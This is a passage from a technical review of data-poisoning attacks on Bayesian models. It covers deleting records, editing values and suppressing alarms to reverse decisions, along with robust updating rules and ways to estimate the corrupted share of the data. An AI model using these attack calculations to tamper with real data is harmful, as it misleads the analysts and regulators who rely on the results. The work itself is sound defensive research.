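$$\alpha_j = \mu_\alpha + \beta_{\text{uranium}}\,u_j + \sigma_\alpha z_j$$

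The first two terms describe a trend across all 85 counties in $u_j$, the standardised log-uranium content of county $j$'s soil. The last term lets each county depart from that trend, typically by about $\sigma_\alpha$. Individual homes vary around their county's level with standard deviation $\sigma_y$.

Statisticians call the resulting compromise partial pooling. If the trend were known, the estimate for a county with $n_j$ basement readings would be a weighted average of the county's own mean and the trend's prediction, with this weight on the county's own mean:

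$$\frac{n_j/\sigma_y^2}{n_j/\sigma_y^2 + 1/\sigma_\alpha^2}$$

For example, with $\sigma_y = 0.8$, $\sigma_\alpha = 0.2$ and five local readings, the county's own data receive a weight of 24% and the trend receives 76%. An attacker who shifts the trend by deleting homes elsewhere therefore moves the county's estimate by 76% of that shift.

The seven deleted homes came from five counties with different uranium levels. Naveiro and colleagues split the fall in Lake County's expected health cost into two parts by evaluating the cost at the average parameter values before and after the attack. A lower predicted radon level accounted for 173 and a smaller $\sigma_y$ for another 46. The parameter $\sigma_y$ measures spread in the logarithm of radon, but health costs rise with the radon level itself. For a given average of the logarithm, more spread therefore means more homes with very high radon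 and a higher expected cost. This is why the attacker can benefit from deleting homes far above or below the trend. Two of the deleted homes, in Carver County, had low radon, and removing them raised the expected cost in Carver while the cost in Lake County fell.

With six deletions, the search only brought the two actions level, to within sampling error. With a budget of seven, the regulator preferred to do nothing by 24, with a simulation error of about 2. The search was modest, with at most 24 rounds of 600 posterior draws each.

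### Changing values instead of deleting records

An attacker who can edit records has more freedom. *Posterior attraction with exponential-family likelihoods and their conjugate priors* (Caballero, Naveiro and Lunday, 2026) studies an attacker who can alter the values of continuous data. According to Naveiro and colleagues, the analysis covers models whose posterior has a formula, like the cold store's, and the attacker must specify the whole target posterior.

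The covariance argument carries over to edited values. Differentiating the log posterior with respect to $x_i$ instead of $w_i$ gives

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial x_i}\,\mathbb{E}[h] = \mathrm{Cov}\!\left(h,\; \frac{\partial}{\partial x_i}\log p(x_i \mid \theta)\right)$$

so posterior samples again suffice. In the cold store this equals the posterior variance, 0.05, for every reading. Each degree added to any one reading moves the mean by a twentieth of a degree.

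Some attackers have no preferred answer and only want the analyst's to be wrong. *Indiscriminate Disruption of Conditional Inference on Multivariate Gaussians* (2024) studies an attacker who alters the observed values in a set of jointly normal variables to disrupt inference about the rest. The posterior covariance of the unobserved variables does not depend on the observed values, so the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the clean and corrupted posteriors is half the squared distance between their means, scaled by that covariance. In the cold store, shifting the mean by 0.4 degrees gives a divergence of $0.4^2 \times 20.01/2$, or 1.6, and doubling the shift quadruples it. Since the divergence has no upper limit, the attacker must weigh increasing it against the risk that the altered values look implausible.

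*Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025) sets a similar target for the posterior predictive distribution, but its attacker alters only the input to a fitted model.

### Forecasts and hidden states

A filter that tracks a changing quantity gives recent records more influence than older ones. In the cold store with a wandering temperature, the filter settles at a gain of 0.27, so the latest measurement contributes 27% of the next forecast, the one before it 20%, and the one ten steps before the latest about 1%. An attacker who adds 1 degree to each of the last five measurements moves the next forecast by 0.79 degrees. The same change to five of twenty readings of a constant temperature moves the estimate by 0.25 degrees. A stress test for a forecast therefore has to account for when a record arrives as well as its value.

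Naveiro (2021), in *Adversarial attacks against Bayesian forecasting dynamic models*, treats the attack as a decision problem in which the attacker chooses how to alter the data. Dang-Nhu, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Probabilistic Autoregressive Forecasting Models*, attack neural networks that output a probability distribution for each future step. These networks forecast by simulation, so the main difficulty was calculating how a simulated average responds to a small change in the input. The method also covers forecasts that take some later observations into account.

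A hidden Markov model is a state-space model in which the hidden state takes one of a few values, such as "sound" or "faulty" for a machine. An analyst may use it to infer the current state from the data so far (filtering), an earlier state from the whole record (smoothing), or the most likely sequence of states (decoding). *Manipulating Hidden-Markov-Model Inferences by Corrupting Batch Data* (Caballero, Camacho and colleagues, 2024) formulates attacks on all three using adversarial risk analysis, in which one side uses probabilities to describe its uncertainty about the other.

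Suppressing a single alarm can change the filtered state enough to change a decision. Suppose a machine switches between working and faulty with probability 0.05 at each step, and an alarm sounds with probability 0.8 if it is faulty and 0.1 if it is working. After a long quiet spell, three alarms in a row raise the probability of a fault from 1.5% to 97%. If the attacker suppresses the first alarm, the probability still reaches 82%. If the attacker suppresses the last one instead, it is only 46%, and an analyst who stops the machine at 50% lets it run. One more genuine alarm would raise the probability to 87%, so the attacker has to keep interfering unless a short delay is enough. Limiting extreme values doesn't prevent this attack, because the absence of an alarm is an ordinary observation.

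Koch's (2024) master's thesis, *Metaheuristics for White-box Path Attraction Attacks in Hidden Markov Models*, studies attacks that pull the inferred state sequence towards one the attacker has chosen. The preliminary results suggest that some combinations of model and attack severely degrade performance, and Koch proposes more complex models or added noise as possible remedies.

### What a passed test leaves open

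A successful attack proves that a conclusion is fragile, since the analyst can refit the model and see the conclusion reverse, but a failed search is much weaker evidence of robustness. With the Kullback-Leibler objective, the problem in fractional weights is convex, so a downhill search cannot get stuck in a false minimum. The more flexible discrepancy that Naveiro and colleagues use doesn't guarantee this, so their search may stop at a point that is only locally best. Rounding to whole records adds an error under either objective. In the simulations of Carreau and colleagues, this error was large enough that some attacks with a bigger budget ended further from their target than attacks with a smaller one.

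The choice of target can hide a weakness too. Carreau and colleagues also ran the microcredit attack with one deletion allowed and a target that raised the loan effect by 100. The search did not delete the extreme outlier, because removing it would have pushed the noise estimate too far from the target posterior, and the effect moved only from −4.71 to −3.67. When they raised the target shift to 10,000, the search deleted the outlier. An analyst who had run only the first version would have thought the result much more stable.

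Monitoring only the posterior mean misses attacks that change the posterior's uncertainty. In a simulated regression with 100 records, 25 changes doubled the posterior standard deviation of the slope. Naveiro and colleagues found that 100 changes to 200 records raised the variance of one coefficient from 0.014 to more than 0.2 while moving its mean by at most 0.15. Such an attack could persuade a regulator that the evidence is too weak to act on, without shifting the best estimate much.

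The test also covers only the manipulations the analyst thought to include. Reversing the cold-store decision takes three deletions, but an attacker who can edit values needs to change only one reading, by about 4.1 degrees.

Finally, the analyst has to run the test on the data that arrived, which may already be corrupt. Suppose the attacker has turned the cooling on by raising the four lowest cold-store readings by 2 degrees. Reversing that decision would take four deletions, one more than on the clean data. The alteration reduced the spread of the readings and moved the mean from below the threshold to the same distance above it, so the poisoned conclusion looks slightly more robust than the true one.

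## Updating rules that limit the effect of corrupted data

If a stress test shows that a few altered records could reverse a conclusion, the analyst can change the updating rule so that no single record has much influence. The easiest way is to change the noise model. More elaborate rules replace the likelihood with another measure of fit, but they add constants that the analyst has to set and make the posterior harder to interpret.

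### A likelihood with heavier tails

Suppose a reading lies $r$ noise standard deviations above $\theta$. The derivative of its log-likelihood with respect to $\theta$ measures how hard the reading pulls the estimate towards itself. Under the normal model this pull is $r$, so a reading 100 degrees too high pulls 100 times as hard as one that is 1 degree too high.

A Student-t distribution resembles a normal one near its centre but gives much more probability to extreme values. Its tails get heavier as its degrees of freedom, $\nu$, get smaller. Up to a constant, the log-likelihood of a reading and its pull are

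$$-\frac{\nu+1}{2}\log\left(1+\frac{r^2}{\nu}\right), \qquad \frac{(\nu+1)\,r}{\nu+r^2}$$

With 4 degrees of freedom, the pull is $5r/(4+r^2)$, which rises to 1.25 at $r = 2$ and then falls towards zero. In the cold store, a false reading of 105 degrees has a pull of 0.05 and moves the estimate by about 0.003 degrees, compared with 5 degrees under the normal model. The analyst changes one line of the model and draws posterior samples as before.

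The t likelihood in effect gives each reading its own weight, $5/(4+r^2)$, which is 1.25 at the centre and 0.0005 for the reading of 105. Another method makes such weights explicit by raising each record's likelihood to an unknown power, which has its own prior. Marusic, Avella Medina and Rush (2025), in *A theoretical framework for M-posteriors*, show that a gamma prior on the powers turns a normal model into one with tails like those of the Cauchy distribution, which is a t with 1 degree of freedom. They also prove that for some likelihoods, including the t with 4 degrees of freedom, an attacker must corrupt at least half the readings to push the posterior arbitrarily far.

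Heavy tails give little protection against false readings that look ordinary. When the attacker raises the four lowest of the twenty readings by 2 degrees, the centre of the t posterior typically moves by 0.39 degrees, compared with 0.40 under the normal model, so the cooling still turns on.

### Discounting every record equally

A tempered posterior raises the whole likelihood to a power $\eta$ between 0 and 1:

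$$\pi_\eta(\theta \mid x) \propto \pi(\theta)\prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i \mid \theta)^{\eta}$$

With $\eta = 0.5$, the twenty readings count as ten. If one of them is 105, the posterior mean is still 10.0, and the posterior standard deviation rises only from 0.22 to 0.32. The exponent reduces the influence of the false reading and the nineteen genuine ones by the same factor, so their relative weights do not change. The analyst would have to lower $\eta$ to about 0.009 for the 95% interval to reach 5, and the twenty readings together would then count for less than a fifth of one reading. Marusic and colleagues prove that in large samples a single exponent affects the spread of the posterior but not its centre.

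The statisticians Miller and Dunson proposed the coarsened posterior, which assumes only that the observed data lie within some distance of data from the model. If that distance is relative entropy and the tolerance has an exponential distribution, the result is close to a tempered posterior with exponent $a/(a+n)$, where a larger $a$ expresses more trust in the model. With $a = 100$, twenty readings keep 83% of their weight, but twenty thousand count as only about 100, so the interval stops shrinking. If one reading in twenty is near 105, the posterior from twenty thousand readings has a standard deviation of 0.1 instead of 0.007, but it still centres on 10. Jacobs and colleagues likewise criticise coarsening because it addresses the coverage of the intervals but keeps a target that is not robust.

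### Replacing the log-likelihood

To limit false readings more than genuine ones, the analyst can change the measure of fit itself. A generalised posterior replaces the negative log-likelihood with a loss $\ell(x,\theta)$ of the analyst's choice:

$$\pi_\beta(\theta \mid x) \propto \pi(\theta)\,\exp\left(-\beta\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(x_i,\theta)\right)$$

The constant $\beta$ is the temperature, which many papers call the learning rate. It sets the weight of the loss relative to the prior. Setting $\beta = 1$ and $\ell = -\log p$ gives Bayes' rule.

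One widely studied choice is the density-power loss, which Basu and colleagues introduced in 1998. *Robust Empirical Bayes Small Area Estimation with Density Power Divergence* (2017) gives its form for a single observation, here with the sign reversed to make it a loss:

$$\ell_\alpha(x,\theta) = \frac{1}{1+\alpha}\int p(t \mid \theta)^{1+\alpha}\,dt - \frac{1}{\alpha}\,p(x \mid \theta)^{\alpha}$$

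As the power $\alpha$ approaches zero, the loss approaches the negative log-likelihood, apart from constants. When $\alpha$ is positive, each reading's pull is multiplied by the model's density at that reading, raised to the power $\alpha$. In the cold store, the integral does not depend on $\theta$, so with $\alpha = 0.5$ the pull is proportional to $r\exp(-r^2/4)$.

| Distance $r$ of the reading | Normal | Student-t, 4 degrees of freedom | Density-power, $\alpha = 0.5$ |
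|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.18 | 0.86 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.25 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.15 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.86 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.05 | 0 |

The columns are on different scales, so only the changes within a column are meaningful. The density-power pull peaks at $r = 1.41$ and has almost vanished at 5. About one genuine reading in six lies at least 1.41 from the centre, so the most damaging false reading is one that the analyst would also see in clean data.

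The gamma divergence uses the same powers of the density but takes logarithms of the averages:

$$-\frac{1}{\gamma}\log\left(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}p(x_i \mid \theta)^{\gamma}\right) + \frac{1}{1+\gamma}\log\int p(t \mid \theta)^{1+\gamma}\,dt$$

If the noise level is known, this loss and the density-power loss have the same minimum, but they differ when the analyst also estimates the noise. If a share $\epsilon$ of the readings lies so far away that the model gives it almost no density, the average in the first term shrinks by the factor $1-\epsilon$ for every plausible parameter value. The logarithm turns this factor into an added constant, which doesn't affect the fit. In the density-power loss, the factor weakens one term but not the other, so with a fifth of the data far away and a power of 0.5, the fitted noise level settles about 9% too high. *Divergence-based Robust Generalised Bayesian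 Inference for Directional Data via von Mises-Fisher models* (2025) compares the two losses for directional data and derives the influence of a single observation on each posterior mean.

A third option is the maximum mean discrepancy, which the attackers of the previous section used to measure distance from their target. Here it measures the distance between the data and the model:

$$\mathbb{E}\,k(Y,Y') - \frac{2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}\,k(x_i,Y) + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j}k(x_i,x_j)$$

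where $Y$ and $Y'$ are independent draws from the model and the kernel $k$ scores the similarity of two values. The analyst can estimate this by simulation, so it suits models whose likelihood has no usable formula. A common kernel is $\exp(-(x-y)^2/2h^2)$ with bandwidth $h$. In the cold store it gives a pull proportional to $r\exp(-r^2/(2h^2+2))$. A bandwidth of 1 degree therefore reproduces the density-power pull with power 0.5. With a bandwidth of 10 degrees, the pull keeps growing until $r$ is about 10, and four false readings at that distance move the estimate by about 1.5 degrees. When Jacobs and colleagues tested such a method on a standard benchmark, its robustness depended heavily on small changes in the bandwidth.

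### The posterior influence function

The pull describes one reading's effect on an estimate. The posterior influence function describes its effect on the whole posterior. Let $F_n$ be the distribution that puts weight $1/n$ on each record, and move a small share $\epsilon$ of the total weight to a new value $x_0$. The function is the rate at which the posterior density then changes:

$$\mathrm{PIF}(x_0,\theta) = \frac{d}{d\epsilon}\,\pi\big(\theta \mid (1-\epsilon)F_n + \epsilon\,\delta_{x_0}\big)\Big|_{\epsilon=0}$$

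where $\delta_{x_0}$ is a distribution with all its weight on $x_0$. *On Robust Pseudo-Bayes Estimation for the Independent Non-homogeneous Set-up* (2019) credits the statisticians Ghosh and Basu with the first measure of this kind. They used it to show that the ordinary posterior has unbounded influence while the density-power posterior can have bounded influence.

Marusic and colleagues derive a general formula. With the temperature absorbed into the loss,

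$$\mathrm{PIF}(x_0,\theta) = n\,\pi_n(\theta)\,\big(D(x_0,\theta) - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_n}[D(x_0,\cdot)]\big), \qquad D(x_0,\theta) = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(x_i,\theta) - \ell(x_0,\theta)$$

Here $D$ measures how much better $\theta$ fits the new value than the average record. The density rises at values of $\theta$ where $D$ exceeds its posterior average. Multiplying by $\theta$ and integrating gives the influence on the posterior mean, $n\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_n}(\theta, D)$. In the cold store under the normal model, this influence is almost exactly $x_0 - 5$. Moving one twentieth of the weight to 105 therefore shifts the mean by 5 degrees, which matches the direct calculation.

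Their main result is that a bounded pull gives a bounded posterior influence function, subject to conditions on the prior. For a loss that is convex in $\theta$ and grows without limit, the prior density only has to be bounded. One such loss is the Huber loss, which is $r^2/2$ up to a threshold $c$ and $c|r| - c^2/2$ beyond it, so the pull of any reading is at most $c$. For a loss whose pull falls back towards zero, the prior must also have thin enough tails. If the prior has finite variance as well, the influence on the posterior mean is bounded too, which bounded influence on the density at each $\theta$ does not guarantee by itself.

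The Huber loss can also help when the data are genuine but the model assumes the wrong shape for their distribution. Marusic and colleagues generated 2,000 points from three lopsided clusters and fitted a normal mixture model that infers the number of clusters from the data. The model found five clusters with the normal likelihood and three with the Huber loss.

### When a fixed share of the data is false

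The influence function is a derivative at $\epsilon = 0$, so it may not accurately describe the effect of an attacker who controls a fifth of the records ($\epsilon = 0.2$). Two calculations for the cold store show what the derivative can miss.

Suppose the attacker places four of the twenty readings 1.41 standard deviations above the centre, where the density-power pull is greatest. Their combined pull is $4 \times 0.86 = 3.4$. For each degree the estimate moves, the sixteen genuine readings pull back by an average of 0.54 each, or 8.7 in total. To first order, the estimate therefore shifts by 3.4/8.7, or about 0.39 degrees. The same readings would shift the ordinary posterior mean by only 0.28 degrees. The robust rule does worse here because it also discounts genuine readings away from the centre, which weakens their opposing pull.

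The second calculation concerns false readings so remote that the influence function at their value is close to zero. Genuine readings scatter around their centre, while an attacker can make all the false ones identical. With a power of 0.5, a genuine reading therefore adds on average 82% as much to the fit at the true value as a false reading does to the fit at the false value. This means that in a large sample, an attacker with more than 45% of the readings can still make any single remote value fit better than the true one.

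Fujisawa and colleagues, whose own method also estimates the contaminated share, attribute the bias under a fixed share of false data to the average of $p(x \mid \theta)^\gamma$ over those data. This average is 61% of its value at the centre for readings at $r = 1.41$ and 0.2% for readings at $r = 5$.

A breakdown point describes a fixed share of corrupted records, and Marusic and colleagues extend the idea from estimates to whole posteriors. For the Huber loss with a flat prior, the breakdown point is half the records. With a normal prior, the Huber posterior never breaks down in this sense, but false readings can still move it far. If eleven of the twenty readings are false and very high, they outnumber the other nine by two, and with $c = 1$ the posterior mean settles near 200 degrees under the cold store's prior. If all twenty are false and very high, it settles near 2,000.

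Losses with an upper limit, including the density-power loss in the cold store, never break down either, as long as the prior has a finite variance. Marusic and colleagues consider this undesirable because the resulting posterior cannot reveal a catastrophic failure. They recommend robust losses that still grow without limit.

### Rho-posteriors

The rho-posterior comes with a guarantee for a fixed share of bad data. Baraud and Birgé introduced it in 2020, and it judges a parameter value by comparing it with its competitors. To compare $\theta$ with a competitor $\theta'$, it replaces the logarithm of the likelihood ratio with a bounded contrast:

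$$\psi(u) = \frac{\sqrt{u}-1}{\sqrt{u}+1}, \qquad \hat R(\theta,\theta') = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\psi\left(\frac{p(x_i \mid \theta')}{p(x_i \mid \theta)}\right)$$

The contrast lies between −1 and 1, and when the two likelihoods are close, $4\psi(u)$ nearly equals $\log u$. In the cold store, the false reading of 105 favours 10 degrees over 5 by 487.5 on the log scale but by only 1 on the contrast scale. A genuine reading of 5 contributes −0.996, so if all nineteen genuine readings were 5, the total including the false reading would be −17.9, strongly in favour of 5 degrees.

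The method also copes with the model in which readings are uniform between 0 and $\theta$. There, all but about two of the $n$ readings lie below 0.1. Closeness in this theory means the squared Hellinger distance,

$$\mathcal{H}^2(P,Q) = \frac12\int\big(\sqrt{p(x)}-\sqrt{q(x)}\big)^2dx$$

which runs from 0 to 1. The model with $\theta = 0.1$ is within $5/(4n)$ of the true distribution. Maximum likelihood must instead set $\theta$ to the largest reading, and its expected squared distance from the truth stays above 0.38 however much data arrive. When the contrast compares 0.1 with 0.8, a reading of 0.8 contributes 1, and each reading below 0.1 contributes −0.48. Two stray readings therefore lose easily to 98 others.

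The original rho-posterior scores each $\theta$ by its worst comparison with any competitor. This requires a search of the whole parameter space for every value of $\theta$, and the method remained theoretical. The 2026 version by Khribch and Alquier replaces the worst case with a smooth average that gives most weight to the strongest competitors:

$$\Lambda_\lambda(\theta) = \frac1\lambda\log\int e^{\lambda \hat R(\theta,\theta')}\,\pi(\theta')\,d\theta', \qquad \hat\rho_\lambda(\theta) \propto \pi(\theta)\,e^{-\lambda\Lambda_\lambda(\theta)}$$

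The variational approximation fits two normal distributions, one for the parameter and one for the competitor. An optimiser adjusts the first to lower the objective and the second to raise it.

For the exact version with $\lambda = n/8$, Khribch and Alquier prove that, with probability at least $1-2\delta$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\hat\rho_\lambda}\big[\mathcal{H}^2(P^*,P_\theta)\big] \le 104\,\mathcal{H}^2(P^*,P_{\theta_0}) + \frac{384\,d}{n}\log\left(\frac{13\,e\,c\,n}{48\,d}\right) + \frac{192\log(1/\delta)}{n}$$

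where $P^*$ is the true distribution of the data, $P_{\theta_0}$ is the closest member of the model, and $c$ and $d$ describe how much prior probability lies near $\theta_0$. A similar bound holds for the variational version if its family of distributions is flexible enough. The first term covers any fixed amount of contamination, which the influence function cannot do.

The bound's constants are too large for most practical uses. Under Huber contamination with share $\epsilon$, the squared Hellinger distance from $P^*$ to the clean model is at most $1-\sqrt{1-\epsilon}$, or about $\epsilon/2$. Since this squared distance never exceeds 1, the bound is informative only if $\epsilon$ is below about 1.9%. For 95% confidence, the bound's last term alone exceeds 1 unless there are more than 700 observations. The proof also requires independent observations, so it does not cover strong contamination.

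The rho-posterior seems to perform much better in experiments than the bound guarantees. Khribch and Alquier tested it on three simple models, generating 1,000 data sets of 200 observations for each and contaminating up to 10% of the observations. In one model, the false data came from a normal distribution 8 standard deviations away from the true one. In another, they came from a Poisson distribution with mean 30 instead of 3. In the third, genuine values lay between 0 and 1 and false ones were above 101. A single false value there raises the maximum likelihood estimate to about 102, but the rho-posterior stayed near the true value of 1.

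In a regression on a smooth curve with 13 coefficients, 10% contamination raised the risk, a measure of squared error, from 0.07 to 0.14 for the rho-posterior and from near zero to over 2 for least squares and the ordinary posterior. With ten correlated predictors and more extreme noise, the risk was below 4 for the rho-posterior and over 150 for least squares. On two real data sets, one of house prices and one of shellfish, the rho-posterior was only about as good as regression with the Huber loss, which is much simpler to run.

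The experimenters placed all these false values at random and far from the genuine ones, so the experiments did not test an attacker who chooses plausible values. The experiments on simulated data also used $\lambda = n/2$, four times the temperature in the theorem and outside the range that its proof allows.

### Choosing the power, and its cost on clean data

A robust rule discards some genuine information. For a normal model with known noise, the density-power estimate with power $\alpha$ has a variance on clean data $(1+\alpha)^3/(1+2\alpha)^{3/2}$ times that of the ordinary mean. At $\alpha = 0.5$, its efficiency, the inverse of this ratio, is 84%, so the estimate from twenty readings is about as precise as the ordinary mean of seventeen.

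| Rule | Most harmful distance $r$ | Shift from four of twenty readings placed there | Efficiency on clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density-power, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 3.16 | 0.55 | 99% |
| Density-power, $\alpha = 0.25$ | 2.00 | 0.42 | 94% |
| Density-power, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 1.41 | 0.39 | 84% |
| Density-power, $\alpha = 1$ | 1.00 | 0.43 | 65% |
| Student-t, 4 degrees of freedom | 2.00 | 0.40 | 93% |

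The shifts are first-order calculations in degrees. Raising the power above 0.5 wastes data and also increases the worst-case shift, because the genuine readings lose influence faster than the false ones. The t likelihood has almost the same worst-case shift as the best density-power rule but loses less than half as much efficiency. The density-power loss is better if the false readings are 3 to 5 standard deviations out, where the t likelihood still gives them substantial influence. Even the median, which has the smallest worst-case bias, would shift by about 0.32 degrees, enough to switch the cooling on.

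A robust loss can also be biased on clean data when the noise is skewed. Marusic and colleagues show this for exponentially distributed data, such as waiting times. Long waits are normal in such data, but a loss that limits extreme values reduces their influence, so the posterior concentrates around the wrong rate. Marusic and colleagues remove this bias by calculating the average gradient that clean data would produce at the true value and subtracting it from the loss's gradient.

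### Setting the temperature

Bayes' rule fixes the scale of the log-likelihood, but nothing fixes the scale of a chosen loss. The temperature therefore determines how wide the posterior is. Let $J$ be the average second derivative of the loss with respect to $\theta$, and $I$ the average of its squared first derivative. In large samples, the posterior variance is about $1/(n\beta J)$, while the centre of the posterior varies from one sample to another with variance $I/(nJ^2)$. The two agree when

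$$\beta = \frac{J}{I}$$

For the density-power loss in the cold store, $J$ is 0.344 and $I$ is 0.141, so $\beta$ should be 2.44. If the analyst leaves $\beta$ at 1, the posterior standard deviation is 0.38 instead of 0.24, and the nominal 95% interval contains the true value about 99.8% of the time on clean data.

*Learning rate selection via weighted Fisher divergence* (Onizuka, 2026) extends this rule to several parameters, which must all share a single constant $\beta$. Suppose the loss has the same curvature in two directions, but its squared slope is four times as large on average in the second. An earlier rule by Lyddon and colleagues, which matches the two kinds of spread in another way, gives $\beta = 0.625$, and the nominal 95% interval for the second parameter covers it 79% of the time. One of Onizuka's rules, which divides the sum of the curvatures by the sum of the squared slopes,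 gives $\beta = 0.4$ and coverage of 88%, but the interval for the first parameter becomes much too wide. Onizuka proves that this rule never gives a larger $\beta$ than the earlier one, so its intervals are at least as wide.

Other methods tune the temperature $\beta$ computationally. Syring and Martin resample the data, refit the posterior many times and adjust $\beta$ until the intervals reach the desired coverage. According to Onizuka, a comparison by Wu and Martin found that this method tends to give the best coverage, though no method dealt reliably with severe misspecification. Syring and Martin's procedure has to be repeated for each coverage level, and it can need too many posterior samples to be practical in models with many parameters.

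Zafar and Nicholls (2024), in *Exploring Learning Rate Selection in Generalised Bayesian Inference using Posterior Predictive Checks*, suggest a method that needs less computation: choose the temperature at which data simulated from the fitted model resemble the real data. *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?* (2026) proves that this check gives no information about the temperature in the normal linear model. The temperature is hard to infer from predictions because it can have little effect on them. In the cold store example, halving it changes the predictive standard deviation only from 1.02 to 1.05.

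An error in the temperature makes the intervals too wide or too narrow. *Calibration-Free Robust Bayesian Inference for Discrete Unnormalized Models* (2026) tested a related robust method with its calibrated temperature multiplied by factors from a quarter to four. Intervals were too wide at the lower values and had substantial undercoverage at the higher ones. In large samples, quadrupling the calibrated temperature halves the interval's width, which reduces the coverage of a 95% interval to about 67%.

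An attacker can affect the calibration too, since the analyst estimates $I$ and $J$ from the same data. With a reading of 105 and the ordinary log-likelihood, the formula gives a temperature of about 0.002 and an interval from −0.5 to 16.7 degrees. The analyst can at least tell from such a wide interval that something is wrong. False readings that reduce the spread of the data can instead make the interval too narrow.

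### What a credible interval means afterwards

An ordinary 95% credible interval means that, given the model and prior, the analyst should assign 95% probability to the parameter lying inside it. McAlinn and Takanashi (2026), in *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?*, prove that a generalised posterior has this meaning only if the loss is a negative log-likelihood, up to its scale and a term that depends on the data alone. Their test is whether the integral of $\exp(-\beta\,\ell(x,\theta))$ over all possible data $x$ is finite and the same for every $\theta$.

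The Huber loss passes this test in the cold store, so it corresponds to an unusual but genuine noise distribution. The density-power loss fails because it levels off for distant readings, which makes the integral infinite. McAlinn and Takanashi call a posterior built from a loss that fails the test a decision posterior. It is a rule for spreading choices over parameter values that balances expected loss against distance from a default distribution. An analyst can still calibrate its intervals to contain the target in 95% of repeated samples, but cannot read them as betting odds.

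Generalised posteriors also make models harder to compare. Adding a term to the loss that depends only on the data leaves the posterior unchanged but rescales its normalising constant. In ordinary Bayesian practice, the ratio of two models' normalising constants measures the evidence for one over the other, but here that ratio is arbitrary unless the analyst adds further assumptions. Without them, the analyst can't use it to choose between a density-power fit and a normal one.

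A calibrated interval covers the parameter value that minimises the average loss over the contaminated data, and the attacker has moved that value. With 400 of 2,000 readings placed where they bias the estimate most, the density-power posterior centres near 5.39 degrees, with an interval of roughly 0.05 degrees on either side. The true value of 5.0 lies outside this interval even with correct calibration, so the interval also needs the allowance for maximum bias.

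### Bayes as a game against an adversary

Husain and Knoblauch (2022), in *Adversarial Interpretation of Bayesian Inference*, argue that Bayesian updating is adversarially robust even without any of these changes. Their starting point is that the posterior solves an optimisation problem, a view that *Generalized Variational Inference* (2019) develops at length. If $L(\theta)$ is the total loss on the data, the posterior is the distribution $q$ that minimises

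$$\mathbb{E}_q[L(\theta)] + d_{KL}(q,\pi)$$

A standard identity writes the divergence from the prior as a maximum over functions $h$ of the parameter. Substituting it gives

$$\min_q\,\max_h\;\Big\{\mathbb{E}_q[L(\theta)+h(\theta)] - \log\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[e^{h(\theta)}\big]\Big\}$$

This is a game in which the analyst chooses $q$ and an imaginary adversary adds a penalty $h(\theta)$ to the loss at each parameter value. The prior determines the last term, which counts against the adversary. The posterior is the analyst's best choice against this adversary.

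However, this adversary changes the loss function, not the records. Its best move is $h = -L$ plus a constant, which makes every parameter value equally good. *Bounded-Rationality, Hedging, and Generalization* (2026) finds the same pattern in a related game, where the adversary's best perturbation only reflects how the decision-maker depends on the data.

Altering a record also changes the loss, but the adversary in the game faces a very different penalty for it. Turning one cold-store reading from 5 into 105 adds $5{,}500 - 100\,\theta$ to the loss. Under the clean posterior this raises the expected loss by about 5,000, but the penalty is 505,500, so the adversary would never choose it. A real attacker needs only access to one record. The result of Husain and Knoblauch also covers the ordinary normal posterior, which a single record can move any distance, so robustness in their sense does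 not protect against poisoning.

To defend against an attacker who changes data, the analyst has to include the possible changes in the inference problem. *Distributionally robust posteriors with integral probability metrics*, a researcher's online article, describes an approach that minimises the worst average loss over all data distributions within a chosen distance of the observed one. *Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression* (2025) computes a posterior from the largest loss that a limited shift in each input could cause. In both cases, the analyst must decide beforehand how much the data could have changed.

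## Detecting altered records in a fixed data set

A robust updating rule limits the damage from false records, but it usually doesn't show how many records are false or which ones. An analyst who learned that a fifth of the data was false might refuse to use any of it, and one with a short list of suspect records could check them.

### Estimating the corrupted share

Hölder-Bayes, which Fujisawa and colleagues published in July 2026, assumes Huber contamination and estimates the corrupted share $\epsilon$ of the data together with the model's parameters. The analyst models only the clean data, since nobody can say in advance what an attacker will insert. The method multiplies the model's density by $1-\epsilon$ so that the model accounts for only that fraction of the data.

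It then applies the density-power loss to the scaled density. Let $S$ be the average of $p^\alpha$ over the $n$ records, and $C$ the average to expect if every record came from the model:

$$S(\theta) = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}p(x_i \mid \theta)^{\alpha}, \qquad C(\theta) = \int p(t \mid \theta)^{1+\alpha}\,dt$$

Up to a constant factor, the average loss is

$$\alpha\,(1-\epsilon)^{1+\alpha}\,C(\theta) - (1+\alpha)\,(1-\epsilon)^{\alpha}\,S(\theta)$$

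Setting its derivative with respect to $\epsilon$ to zero gives the share that fits best for a given $\theta$:

$$\hat\epsilon(\theta) = 1 - \frac{S(\theta)}{C(\theta)}$$

In the cold store with $\alpha = 0.5$, a reading $r$ noise standard deviations from the centre contributes $1.22\exp(-r^2/4)$ to the average $S/C$. Genuine readings contribute 1 on average, and a reading of 105 contributes nothing. If one reading in twenty is 105, the average is about 19/20 and the estimated share of altered readings is about 5%. Chance alone moves this estimate by about 5.5 percentage points with twenty readings, and by a tenth of that with 2,000.

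The gamma divergence cannot estimate the share, because the factor $1-\epsilon$ has no effect on its fit.

Kanamori and Fujisawa estimated the share of altered records, $\epsilon$, jointly with the model parameters, $\theta$, in *Robust Estimation under Heavy Contamination using Enlarged Models* (2013), but their method gave a single best value, not a posterior. *On default priors for robust Bayesian estimation with divergences* (2020) still called a Bayesian version challenging because it was unclear what prior to put on $\epsilon$. Fujisawa and colleagues use a uniform prior between 0 and 1 and draw pairs $(\theta, \epsilon)$ from the resulting generalised posterior.

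Fujisawa and colleagues set the temperature to a power of the sample variance, which has the same effect as standardising the data first. The sample variance is quick to compute, but an attacker can influence it. One reading of 105 in the cold store inflates it enough to multiply the temperature by 4.7, which makes the intervals less than half as wide. They note that a more robust measure of spread could replace the sample variance.

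### Scoring individual records

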